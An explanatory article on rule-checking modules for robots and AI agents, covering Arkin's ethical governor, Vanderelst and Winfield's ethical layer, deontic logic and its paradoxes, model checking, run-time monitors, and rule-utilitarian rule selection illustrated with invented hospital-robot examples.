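# Rule-checking modules for AI agents: duties, rule-utilitarian rules, and the use of logic and formal verification

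## What a rule-checking module does

A rule-checking module is the part of an AI agent that checks the agent's proposed behaviour against rules people wrote in advance. The agent can be a robot, an aircraft, or a program in which a language model operates other software. Another component proposes behaviours, and the module permits, blocks or ranks them before the agent acts. Engineers have been building such modules since the 2000s, mostly for robots and usually under the heading of machine ethics.

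Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, built a rule-checking module for a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and tested it in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A second Nao played a human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters could declare either dangerous. In one trial the human ordered the robot to go to B and then set off towards A, which was dangerous. About once a second, the module inferred from the human's gaze where the human was heading. It then simulated five possible actions (walking to A, to B, or to one of three points on the human's predicted path) and scored each by how close to the danger it would leave the human. The module overrode the order, and the robot cut the human off. Once the human had stopped, the robot went to B as told.

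The rules were the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these laws because they are well known and were written with robots in mind, and they claim no special standing for them.

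They call the module the "ethical layer", and it has a military precursor. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with funding from the US Army Research Office and described it in a 2009 book. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives a shorter account. The word "governor" alludes to James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators (the motors and weapons) and prohibits any lethal action that breaks constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The prototype ran in a simulator. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the design. He expected it to carry over to other machines, and in an interview with Robohub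 he mentioned an "intervening" governor that his group had developed for health care.

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) follow Arkin in adding the module as a fourth layer of control, on top of the usual three that handle goals, tasks and movements. A separate layer can catch a bad behaviour just before execution, whatever produced it, and engineers can inspect the layer without understanding the whole controller. Arkin's governor tests logical statements about the situation, whereas Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer runs a simulation and checks the outcome.

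### From candidate to verdict

The work starts with a list of candidate behaviours, which are actions, plans or commands that the agent is considering but has not yet carried out. The list is generated from the agent's goals and current situation. For an agent that runs on a language model, the usual candidate is a tool call, such as a request to delete a file or send a message, and engineers call a check at that point a tool-call gate. If the module only vetoes behaviours, the ordinary controller can supply the whole list. This was not enough for the Nao, because a controller steering towards B would not normally propose stepping into somebody's path. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore added a generator that always puts such options on the list. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, makes the general point that a veto can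 stop a robot from hurting someone but cannot make it act when inaction would let someone get hurt.

Next, the module has to establish the facts by turning sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements that the rules can use. In Arkin's governor, an "evidence generator" produces assertions such as "the target is near a medical facility" and posts them to a shared store, recomputing them for every new candidate. The rules are applied only to these assertions, so a mistake at this stage carries through to every later stage. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can tell legitimate targets from other people and things, with a measure of its own uncertainty, but they concede that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art. Some facts need not come from sensors. For a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a health worker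 or a database could supply the expected benefit of the dose and the harm of skipping it.

Some rules also need a prediction. A ban on attacking targets near cultural landmarks can be checked from the positions of the target and the landmark, but a rule about harm requires a forecast because the harm has not happened yet. The module takes one candidate action and the current state of the world, and predicts what will happen to everyone affected. A component that makes and scores such forecasts is called a consequence engine. The Nao robot used a crude forecast, which assumed that everyone would walk in a straight line at their current speed and stop when they came within half a metre of each other. A lookup table of actions and their usual results would take even less computation, but a simulation can give a correct answer in situations the table doesn't cover.

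Applying the rules turns all this into a verdict. The rules, the facts and any forecasts go in; a yes or no comes out for each candidate, or else a number that allows the module to rank them. The governor gives a yes or no. The Nao's module gives a number, built from a score for each party:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between where the party ends up and the dangerous spot. The score is close to 0 at the spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres, and above 0.9 at 50 centimetres. The module treats the human as in danger unless the human's score is above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of more than about 36 centimetres. If the human is safe and has given no order, the module adds the robot's score to the human's. Otherwise it counts only the human's score.

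Those two cases are the entire encoding of Asimov's laws, and they barely cover obedience. When the human ordered the robot to a dangerous spot and then stayed put, every candidate action left the human equally safe and received the same score. The module therefore had no basis for intervening, and the robot obeyed the order and walked into danger.

In its last step, the module takes the set of verdicts and either releases a behaviour to the actuators, refuses, or sends a message to a person. The Nao's module intervened only when the best and worst candidates differed by more than 0.2. Arkin's governor replaces a forbidden action with an acceptable one or with no action. It then notifies the robot's planner, so that the robot can replan, and reports to the human operator which constraint was at stake. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a message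 to take a prisoner. The general design of the ethical layer also sends the evaluation back to the generator, which can look for better candidates when none of the current ones will do, and produces an explanation in words an untrained user can follow. Vanderelst and Winfield left the explanation out of their experiments.

### Duties and consequences

Most rules state what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). Philosophers call such rules deontic, from the Greek for duty. Prohibiting an action is the same as obliging the agent not to do it, and on the simplest view, any action that no rule prohibits is permitted.

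Arkin's governor is stricter than the simplest view. It lets the robot fire only if firing violates no active prohibition and at least one active obligation requires it, so permission alone is not enough. This seems sensible for weapons, but it would not work for a household robot, which would be idle most of the day because it seldom has a duty to act.

Other designers start from consequences. Bench-Capon, in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, finds many implemented agents in the duty-based and consequence-based traditions, but not in virtue ethics, the third main approach. The consequence-based tradition includes act and rule utilitarianism, and the difference between them matters a great deal for rule-checking. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its own expected consequences for everyone affected. Rule utilitarianism judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would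 have the best expected consequences if agents generally complied with them.

For an engineer, act-utilitarian and rule-utilitarian modules differ mostly in when consequences are estimated. An act-utilitarian module has to estimate them for every candidate action while the agent is running, as the Nao's module does with its five options. A rule-utilitarian designer estimates them beforehand and gives the module a list of obligations and prohibitions, which may look exactly like a list of duties.

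### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that no selected behaviour may break. A soft constraint is one that the agent may break when every alternative is worse. Arkin's governor combines the two, always applying its hard prohibitions first. If they permit a strike, the governor searches over weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that is likely to neutralise the target with the least damage to anyone else. If it finds no proportionate option, the robot does not fire. The governor weighs harms only among the options that the prohibitions allow, so no military benefit can justify breaking a prohibition.

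A rule against bumping into people works poorly as a hard constraint, because breaking it can prevent a greater harm. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a robot that may choose to collide with a person who is about to fall into a hole, since the collision is the lesser harm. If the rule were a hard constraint, the robot would have to let the person fall.

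If all the rules are hard constraints, the module can be left with no permitted action, because every option may break one of them. The governor avoids this problem because it can always hold fire, which its designers count as permissible in all circumstances. Few other agents have a safe way of doing nothing. A car at speed does not, and neither does a robot next to a person who is walking into danger. The designers of agents like these have to decide in advance which rules should give way.

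### Who checks the checker?

Even a tiny rule set can go wrong without any conflict between the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield ran their unaltered module in an arena with two humans, each walking towards a different dangerous spot. The robot went for the human furthest from danger, although a sensible rescuer would stop the closest one first and then try for the other. The module was maximising the summed score that a single action could achieve, and it had no way to represent saving one person and then another. Its designers had not foreseen this, and they concluded that such modules need formal verification, which means checking a system mathematically against a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do.

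Verification is much easier when an agent's decisions come from a program with readable reasons, as they do in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong; desires are its long-term goals; intentions are the plans it has adopted and is pursuing. The agent repeatedly stores new perceptions as beliefs, uses its beliefs and goals to select a rule from its program, and carries out the rule's steps. Selecting a rule is a logical deduction, so an engineer can read off why the agent did what it did, which is close to impossible with a neural network. Bremner and colleagues rewrote the decision-making part of an ethical layer as a BDI program for this reason.

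Theorem proving is the derivation of a statement from axioms by mechanical inference. A rule-checking module can use it to determine whether an action is permitted, with the rules and the current facts as axioms. For example, one constraint in Arkin's governor forbids engaging a target when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Given both assertions, a theorem prover derives that the strike is forbidden, and the derivation also serves as an explanation. A failed search for a proof is harder to interpret, because failing to prove that an action is permitted does not prove that it is forbidden. The designer has to choose what the module does when it can prove neither, and the cautious choice is to block the action.

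Statements about behaviour over time need two more expressions, which logicians call temporal operators. "Always p", written □p, is true if p holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds now or at some later moment. Prohibitions usually become "always" statements, such as "it is always the case that the drone is not firing near a landmark". Obligations often need "eventually", as in "if the operator orders a return, the drone eventually lands". This rule sets no time limit, so a drone that lands a year later still satisfies it. A practical specification would add a deadline.

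Model checking uses such statements to test whether the checker always applies its rules. A model checker searches every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach, looking for one that violates the specification. For the landmark rule, that would be a state in which the governor holds the assertion that a landmark is nearby and releases the weapon anyway. If the search finishes without finding such a state, the model contains none. Dennis and colleagues model-checked a consequence engine for the robot near the hole. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because in some states the hole lies between the robot and the human. They did prove a conditional "always" statement about one of the humans: if the robot believes that this human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen.

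The word "believes" matters here because model checking covers what the program does with its information, and that information can be false. A governor that passed every such check would still approve a strike on a chapel that was missing from its map. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

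A run-time monitor is a program that reads events as they happen and checks whether the current run has broken a rule in the specification. It doesn't cover every possible run, but it needs no model of the agent, so it works even when the agent is a neural network that nobody knows how to model-check. It also suits rules that depend on history, such as a requirement to get approval before each deletion, because approved and unapproved deletions look the same and only the earlier events distinguish them. However, a monitor can check only what has happened so far. One shot fired near a landmark shows that an "always not" rule has been broken, but no record without a violation, however long, can show that the rule will hold in future. An "eventually" rule that requires a drone to land is satisfied as soon as the drone lands, but strictly speaking it isn't broken while the drone is still in the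 air.

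## Writing duties, permissions and prohibitions as logical rules

A theorem prover can't use a rule until somebody has written it in a formal language. For duties, the usual choice is a deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published an early one in 1926, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. A checker built on it could therefore never find a broken rule. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a new system in 1951, and one close to it became the standard.

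### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic has one new symbol. Oq means "it ought to be the case that q", where q is any statement that can be true or false, such as "the patient gets the 2 a.m. dose". The rest is ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if ... then". Permission and prohibition follow by definition:

- Pq is short for ¬O¬q. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
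- Fq is short for O¬q. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

The system has three axioms:

1. Every tautology holds. A tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "the robot is moving or it isn't".
2. O(q → r) → (Oq → Or). If "q implies r" ought to be true, and q ought to be true, then r ought to be true. Suppose it ought to be that if the robot enters a room, it knocks. If it ought to enter, it ought to knock.
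3. Oq → ¬O¬q. If q ought to be true, then its opposite is not something that ought to be true. In other words, duties never conflict, and anything obligatory is also permitted.

The system also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives r from q and q → r. Necessitation derives Oq from a proof of q that uses no assumptions about the world. It doesn't allow a step from "the floor is wet" to "the floor ought to be wet", because logic alone can't prove that a floor is wet. It does make every logical truth obligatory, which is odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a convenience that few people have defended on its merits.

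Oq ("q is obligatory") does not imply q, because agents break their duties. Engineers therefore can't use the "always" operator □ from temporal logic to express obligation. If q is always true then it is true now, so a car that "ought" to change lanes in this sense would already be changing lanes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) gives this as a reason for using a deontic logic to write rules for self-driving cars.

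Logicians interpret the O operator using possible worlds. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everyone in them meets every duty that holds in the actual world. Oq is true if q holds in all the ideal worlds, and Pq is true if q holds in at least one. The system handles broken duties poorly because nobody breaks a duty in an ideal world, so the ideal worlds can't be used to work out what to do after somebody has broken one.

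### The surgeon who does not operate

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described an everyday situation that standard deontic logic can't represent. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, move it to a hospital. A surgeon named Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation. If he is going to operate, he ought to tell the patient so, and if he isn't, he ought not to tell the patient that he is. Jones does not operate. With s for "Jones operates" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will operate", the contradiction takes eight lines:

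1. Os (he ought to operate)
2. O(s → t) (it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient)
3. ¬s → O¬t (if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient)
4. ¬s (he doesn't operate)
5. Os → Ot (from line 2, by the second axiom)
6. Ot (from lines 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O¬t (from lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬t (from line 6, by the third axiom)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, even though a surgeon can fail to operate without any contradiction. This is a serious problem for a rule-checker because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A theorem prover given these four premises could prove that any action is both permitted and forbidden.

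Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, but writing them the same way makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does O(¬s → Jones sets fire to the hospital), because a world in which he operates satisfies any "if he doesn't operate" clause. If line 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from the fact that he doesn't operate. Dropping the third axiom removes the formal contradiction but leaves Jones with a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to. Under the remaining rules, those two duties imply a duty to do both at once, which implies a duty to do anything at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives this as one of several reasons against dropping the axiom.

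Software can find such contradictions, but only if the set of sentences it checks includes the violation. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) translated a similar set, about a man who steals and ought to be punished for it, into the input language of a theorem prover called Hyper, which found the set inconsistent. Lines 1 to 3 of the surgeon case are consistent without line 4, so a designer who tested only the rules would find nothing wrong, and the contradiction would first appear when somebody failed to operate. A useful test therefore assumes, for each duty in turn, that someone has broken it.

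### What to do after a duty has been broken

Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty rule, meaning a rule about what to do when someone has broken another rule. Even a robot that never breaks a rule needs rules of this kind. Bringsjord and colleagues set out to build robots that take only permissible actions and perform all their obligatory ones, and they list the lack of such rules first among the problems facing their approach, because the people who work with the robots will sometimes fail. When a nurse forgets the 2 a.m. dose, the robot needs a rule for whether to give it late, skip it or wake somebody. *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field, mentions other examples from computer science, including deontic specifications of the corrective steps that a computer system must take after a fault, and library databases in which books ought to be returned within three weeks but sometimes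 aren't.

One way to write these rules is with conditional obligation, O(r/q), which means "given q, it ought to be that r". To interpret it, the logician ranks worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into ideal worlds and the rest. O(r/q) is true if r holds in the best of the worlds where q holds. In the best worlds overall, Jones operates and tells the patient. Among the worlds where he doesn't operate, the best are those where he doesn't claim that he will. This single ranking makes all the rules true without contradiction.

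The drawback is that a conditional duty no longer becomes a plain one when its condition is true. The logic does not derive O¬t from O(¬t/¬s) and ¬s. A checker that has to decide whether Jones may speak to the patient therefore can't reach a verdict, even when it has both the conditional duty and the fact that meets its condition. McNamara and Prakken point out that the contradiction returns if the designer adds the missing inference while keeping the one that led from line 2 to line 6 in the Jones example.

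A common compromise allows the inference only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. While Jones can still operate, he ought to operate and tell the patient, but once it is too late, he ought not to say that he will. If only the passage of time can settle the condition, the logic gives no guidance about what Jones should say after he has decided not to operate but while he still could. If his decision is enough to settle it, he can escape the duty to operate by deciding not to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of obligations. The objection seems even stronger for a robot, whose planner could cancel a duty by deleting it from the plan. It would be safer for the module to use a clock or a sensor, rather than the agent's own intentions, to determine what is settled.

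Timing can't help when the violation and the fallback happen together. In a puzzle by the philosopher James Forrester, Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. In a milder version, a robot ought not to hit anyone, but if it does, it ought to hit them slowly. Hitting someone slowly is still hitting them, so standard deontic logic implies that a robot that is going to hit someone ought to hit them. Ranking possible worlds works much better, with worlds without collisions at the top, those with slow collisions below them, and those with fast collisions at the bottom.

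The other main approach uses defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Each rule has a priority, and when two rules whose conditions are true give incompatible conclusions, the checker keeps the one with the higher priority. If the rule for the case where Jones doesn't operate outranks the inference that he ought to tell the patient, the checker concludes only that he ought not to tell the patient. This approach also suits ordinary conflicts, such as when the duty to rush a choking child to hospital overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

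The person who misses lunch has done nothing wrong, but Jones has broken a duty that nothing overrode. The logician Daniel Bonevac proposed a defeasible treatment of such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it blurs this distinction, because the derived duty disappears and nobody can then record that it was broken. This is a problem for a module that has to report violations to the hospital. Defeasible conclusions are also provisional, so the checker has to check again whenever the facts change, because a new fact can withdraw a permission it proved a minute earlier. The logic doesn't supply the priorities either, so somebody has to choose them, as Dennis and colleagues do when they rank rules in what they call an ethical policy.

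### Duties that belong to an agent

Standard deontic logic does not specify who has a duty. For example, "It ought to be that the patient gets the dose" can be true even when two robots on the ward each leave the job to the other. A rule for an agent must therefore specify both the agent and what it brings about.

Some prohibitions can't be written in a logic that doesn't represent agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane Doe and somebody else's child. Jane has a duty not to bring it about that the child is disciplined, and also a duty not to bring it about that the child isn't disciplined, because neither is her business. Without agency, the closest formulas are O¬d and O¬¬d, where d means that the child is disciplined, and these contradict each other. Similarly, a hospital robot should not bring about either answer when a patient is deciding whether to accept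 treatment.

The American philosopher John Horty rejected the obvious fix, which is to read "a ought to see to it that q" as "it ought to be that a sees to it that q", because it fails in gambles. Suppose a robot has medicine to deliver. A short corridor takes 5 minutes if clear and 30 if crowded, and a longer one always takes 10. The best possible future is the one where the robot takes the short corridor and finds it clear. On the "ought to be" reading, only the best futures count, so the robot ought to take the short corridor, however likely it is to be crowded.

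Horty's logic compares actions instead. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's account of it, a history is one complete way in which events could unfold, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The agent sees to it that q if q is true in every history in that set, so that nothing anyone else does can prevent it. One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in some case. An agent ought to see to it that q, which Horty writes as ⊙[a cstit: q], if every undominated action guarantees q. ("Cstit" stands for "Chellas sees to it that", after the logician Brian Chellas.)

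Neither corridor dominates the other, because the short one is better when clear and worse when crowded. The robot therefore has no duty to take either one. But it has a duty to see to it that the medicine arrives within 30 minutes, because both corridors guarantee that. *Agency and obligation* traces the dominance comparison to decision theory, but the comparison uses no probabilities. The robot would have the same duties even if the short corridor were crowded only one night in a thousand.

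On this account, an agent only has duties that it can fulfil. *Session 10*, a teaching page from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example in which it ought to be that Albert wins a medal, but he has no duty to see to it that he wins, because winning isn't in his power. His duty is to perform as well as he can. Bringsjord and colleagues adopt a version of Horty's logic for a similar reason, and use it to prove which code of conduct would keep two intensive-care robots from harming their patients.

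Small differences in wording matter when a formula includes the agent. The first rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules Mobileye proposed for self-driving cars, is not to hit anyone from behind. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this rule in two ways. In the first version, the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens. If the car is on ice and can't avoid a crash, this duty lapses because no action can guarantee its fulfilment. In the second version, the car ought to see to it that it doesn't deliberately cause a collision. This duty still holds on ice, where the car meets it trivially. They consider the second version more practical over long stretches of driving, since no single action now can rule out every later crash.

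They also found a mistake in their first formula for another rule, "right-of-way is given, not taken". Under that formula, no car could proceed unless everyone else had given way. A car already sliding through a junction could comply only by making everyone else give way, which they call unreasonable. They rewrote the rule as "if the car has not been granted right-of-way, it does not proceed". The same objection seems to apply to the new formula, because a car that can't stop can comply only by being granted right-of-way.

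### Five actions on a hospital ward

Even a consistent set of rules with the agents written in will leave some actions out, and the module needs a default for these. Take an invented ward robot with three rules:

1. The robot must not give a patient a medicine that isn't on the patient's chart.
2. If a patient presses the call button, the robot ought to see to it that a nurse gets an alert within five minutes.
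3. The robot may give a patient a medicine that is on the chart and due.

At 2 a.m. the patient in bed 4 presses the button and asks for pain relief. The chart lists only paracetamol, which is due now. The robot's planner generates five possible actions.

| Candidate action | What the rules say | Permitted unless forbidden | Forbidden unless proved permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the paracetamol | Rule 3 permits it | Allow | Allow |
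| Give morphine | Rule 1 forbids it | Block | Block |
| Alert the nurse | Rule 2 requires it | Allow | Allow |
| Bring a glass of water | Nothing | Allow | Block |
| Unplug the patient's heart monitor to charge the robot | Nothing | Allow | Block |

No rule expressly permits the alert, but the third axiom makes every obligatory action permitted, so the cautious default allows it. The table shows which actions the robot may take, but not whether it carries out the obligatory ones. A robot that gave the paracetamol and then did nothing would pass every check on its actions, yet break rule 2 five minutes later.

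The defaults give different answers about the water and the heart monitor. In standard deontic logic it is a theorem that bringing water is either permitted or forbidden, but the three rules don't settle which. Von Wright raised this puzzle about gaps in sets of norms in 1968. A default fills the gap from outside the logic. The permissive default allows an action when the checker fails to prove it forbidden, and the cautious default rejects an action when the checker fails to prove it permitted.

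Incomplete rules therefore lead to different mistakes under the two defaults. Under the permissive default, a missing prohibition lets the robot take a harmful action, and the hospital may find out only afterwards. If a permission is missing under the cautious default, the robot refuses a useful action. The staff will notice a robot that never brings water and can add a rule. But a refusal can also do harm. If a patient collapses without pressing the button, none of the three rules lets the robot call for help. A cautious module needs a few broad permissions for such cases, most obviously permission to alert a person.

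Bringsjord and colleagues choose the cautious default. Their robots perform only actions they can prove permissible, and when the automated reasoning is inconclusive, the robot stops and human overseers decide. This seems right for drugs and life support, provided that an overseer is available. For fetching water, it would make the robot too troublesome to be worth using. A designer could reasonably use different defaults for different kinds of action.

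The cautious default also fails when the rules and facts contradict each other, as in the surgeon case, because the prover can then prove any statement, including that giving morphine is permitted. The cautious module then allows all five actions, while the permissive one, which looks for proofs of prohibition, blocks all five. A module that relies on proofs of permission should check that its premises are consistent before acting on a proof.

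### Exceptions and words like "harm"

Suppose the hospital adds a fourth rule, that the robot may bring water to a patient who asks for it. Some patients must not drink before an operation, so the hospital also adds a fifth, that the robot must not bring water to a fasting patient. As plain "if ... then" rules, these contradict each other when a fasting patient asks for water, because a plain rule still applies whatever other facts are added. A conditional obligation may no longer apply when facts are added. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but it doesn't follow that I should if you ask and I know that it contains poison.

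The designer can write the exception into the rule ("may bring water to a patient who asks and is not fasting") or give the fasting rule a higher priority. The two versions behave differently when the fasting list is missing. With the exception written in, the robot must establish that the patient isn't fasting, which it can't do without the list. With priorities, the fasting rule applies only if the robot has established that the patient is fasting, so without the list the robot brings the water. However, as Furbach and Schon note, "not" in logic programs usually rests on a closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program can't establish as false. A missing list then counts as proof that nobody is fasting, so the robot brings the water even with the exception written in. Where an exception protects someone from serious harm, the rule should require positive evidence that the exception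 doesn't apply.

Vague words are a harder problem, because no choice of logic removes them. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch Asimov's first law as a formula: for any robot, any human and any state of affairs, if the state of affairs is injurious to the human, the robot ought to see to it that it does not happen. The formula is precise about everything except "injurious". It is unclear, for example, whether an injection counts, since it breaks the skin but withholding it may do more harm. The formula also gives every robot a duty to prevent every injury to anyone, even a fall downstairs in another city that the robot has no way to prevent. This conflicts with Horty's logic, in which an agent can't have a duty that it is unable to fulfil.

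Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had the same difficulty with driving rules. They left out two of Mobileye's six rules as too vague to formalise. One requires the car to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other requires it to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. They formalised a third rule, against cutting in recklessly, with one symbol for a reckless cut-in and another for a safe one. The formula requires any cut-in to be safe. This works as logic, but another part of the car has to decide which cut-ins are reckless, and most of the rule's meaning lies in that decision.

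Designers replace the vague word with conditions that a machine can establish. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a hospital's code to classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. Alongside the code, the robot holds general truths, for instance about the order of events in time, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. For the ward robot, "do not harm patients" might first become "do not give a medicine that isn't on the chart". A sensor still can't report that, so the next version might require that the code on the packet matches an active entry in the chart, the chart number matches the patient's wristband, the dose is no larger than the entry states, and the entry's time is within 30 minutes of now. Finding such conditions in written policies is also a large part of checking language-model agents.

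Each step makes the rule easier to check but moves it further from the principle. The 30-minute limit will sometimes stop a harmless dose at 31 minutes. More seriously, if a doctor mistakenly enters ten times the right dose, the packet, wristband, amount and time can all match the prescription, and the module will correctly prove that the rule permits the robot to give that dose.

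## Rules chosen for their consequences

A hospital could defend each of the ward robot's rules as a duty its staff already owe to patients. A designer can also take the rule-utilitarian approach and choose rules by comparing what would happen if agents generally followed them. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley described this approach in 1712. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, that the good of mankind determines the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

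For a rule-checking module, this means two steps. The designer carries out the first before anyone switches the agent on. Let R be a set of rules, w a way that things could turn out, and U(w) the total benefit to everyone affected. The designer chooses

R* = the R with the highest EU(R), where EU(R) = Σ Pr(w | agents generally follow R) × U(w)

EU stands for expected utility. To calculate it, the designer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The module carries out the second step in use, for each candidate behaviour a in situation x:

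The module permits a in x if and only if a breaks no rule in R*.

There is no utility in this second formula. The module doesn't ask whether keeping the rule will do any good this time.

### Harsanyi's version

The economist John Harsanyi worked out the mathematics of the first step. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he treats a moral decision as the choice of a strategy. A strategy assigns an action to every situation the agent might meet, and it must assign the same action to any two situations the agent can't tell apart.

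Sowden (1983), in *The Theory of Rational Decision and the Foundations of Ethics*, sets out the formulas Harsanyi used to compare act and rule utilitarians. In these formulas, a society has n utilitarians and m other people, and the utility of the whole society, W, depends on everyone's strategy.

- An act utilitarian, agent i, chooses sᵢ to maximise W(s₁, ..., sᵢ, ..., sₙ₊ₘ), taking everyone else's strategy as fixed.
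- A rule utilitarian chooses s to maximise W(s, s, ..., s, sₙ₊₁, ..., sₙ₊ₘ), taking only the strategies of the m non-utilitarians as fixed.

In Harsanyi's example, a ballot measure has 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents, and all the opponents are expected to vote. Voting is slightly inconvenient, so an act-utilitarian supporter votes only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because only then would her vote decide the result. This is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule-utilitarian supporters must all follow the same strategy. They all vote, because everybody voting is better than nobody voting.

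A manufacturer that installs one rule set in 1,000 identical robots chooses the strategy of all 1,000, whereas human voters can only hope that others reason as they do. "Everyone follows the rule" is then literally true of the fleet, but nurses, patients and other manufacturers' robots still choose for themselves, so their strategies count as fixed. Identical robots could also do better than Harsanyi's voters, 199 of whom cast unneeded votes. One shared rule could send the robots with serial numbers 1 to 801 to vote and keep the rest at home.

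Harsanyi's *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) adds that a rule utilitarian compares whole moral codes. This matters to a designer because the value of one rule can depend on the others. For example, permission to override a patient's refusal is much less dangerous alongside a rule that a doctor must confirm each override.

### Overriding a patient's refusal

Take an invented example in which 1,000 patients refuse their medication. Giving it to them anyway would help 50 of them, by 20 units of utility each, and harm the other 950, by 2 units each. A robot flags the refusals that it classifies as mistaken. It flags 80% of the patients who would benefit and 10% of those who would not, which makes 40 patients helped and 95 harmed if it overrides every flagged refusal:

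40 × 20 − 95 × 2 = 800 − 190 = 610

That is a gain of about 4.5 for each of the 135 flagged patients, so a module that scores each action separately approves all 135 overrides.

Now suppose that patients know about the practice and trust the hospital less because of it. Some hide their symptoms, and others avoid coming in. If this costs each of the 1,000 patients 1 unit, the totals for three possible rules are:

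| Rule | Effect of the overrides | Lost trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override every refusal | −900 | −1,000 | −1,900 |
| Override flagged refusals | +610 | −1,000 | −390 |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Never override" is the better rule. A more accurate detector wouldn't change this, because even if it flagged all 50 patients who would benefit and nobody else, overriding would gain 1,000 and lose 1,000.

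The case-by-case test misses the lost trust because the whole practice causes it, and a single override adds very little. If the hospital tells patients about the policy when they are admitted, they lose trust before the first override. Harsanyi makes the same argument about promises. One broken promise barely affects people's trust in promises, but if everyone knew that people could break a promise whenever this did slightly more good, nobody could rely on one when making plans. A designer could correct the case-by-case test by subtracting each override's share of the lost trust, about 7.4 units, from its benefit, and the test would then reject every override. But calculating that share requires estimating the effects of the whole practice, which is the first step of the rule-utilitarian method.

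The result also depends on the trust figure. If the loss of trust is c per patient, overriding flagged refusals yields 610 − 1,000c, so it beats "never override" whenever c is below 0.61. Patients' protection from forced medication then depends on a number that nobody can measure to two decimal places. Sen and Williams object in their introduction that utilitarianism, including the rule version, treats people merely as the places where utility occurs. They compare this to an analysis of national petrol consumption, in which individual petrol tanks don't matter. A designer who thinks that patients have a right to refuse would do better to make "never override" a duty, outside the calculation, so that it doesn't disappear when the estimate of c falls to 0.60.

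### What the designer has to supply

The formula for R* can only pick the best of the rules that somebody has thought of. The table leaves out a narrower rule, under which the robot may override a refusal only if two doctors confirm that the patient is delirious. Suppose this rule covers 20 of the patients who would benefit and 5 of those who would not, and that it alarms people much less, subtracting only 0.1 per patient. Its total is 400 − 10 − 100 = 290, which beats "never override". A designer who compared only the three rules in the table would have installed a worse one, and the calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

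The designer must also assume something about who will comply. If the nurses on the ward already override refusals and patients have lost their trust, the 1,000 units are lost whatever the robots do. The robots then do better by overriding flagged refusals, because this gains 610 and loses no further trust. Harsanyi's formula gives the same answer, since it takes the nurses' behaviour as fixed. This result is uncomfortable because it lets other people's bad practice justify the robots in joining in. Philosophers disagree about whether to evaluate a code at one level of acceptance or to average over every level from nobody to everybody. For a fleet of robots, an engineer can at least measure compliance from the logs.

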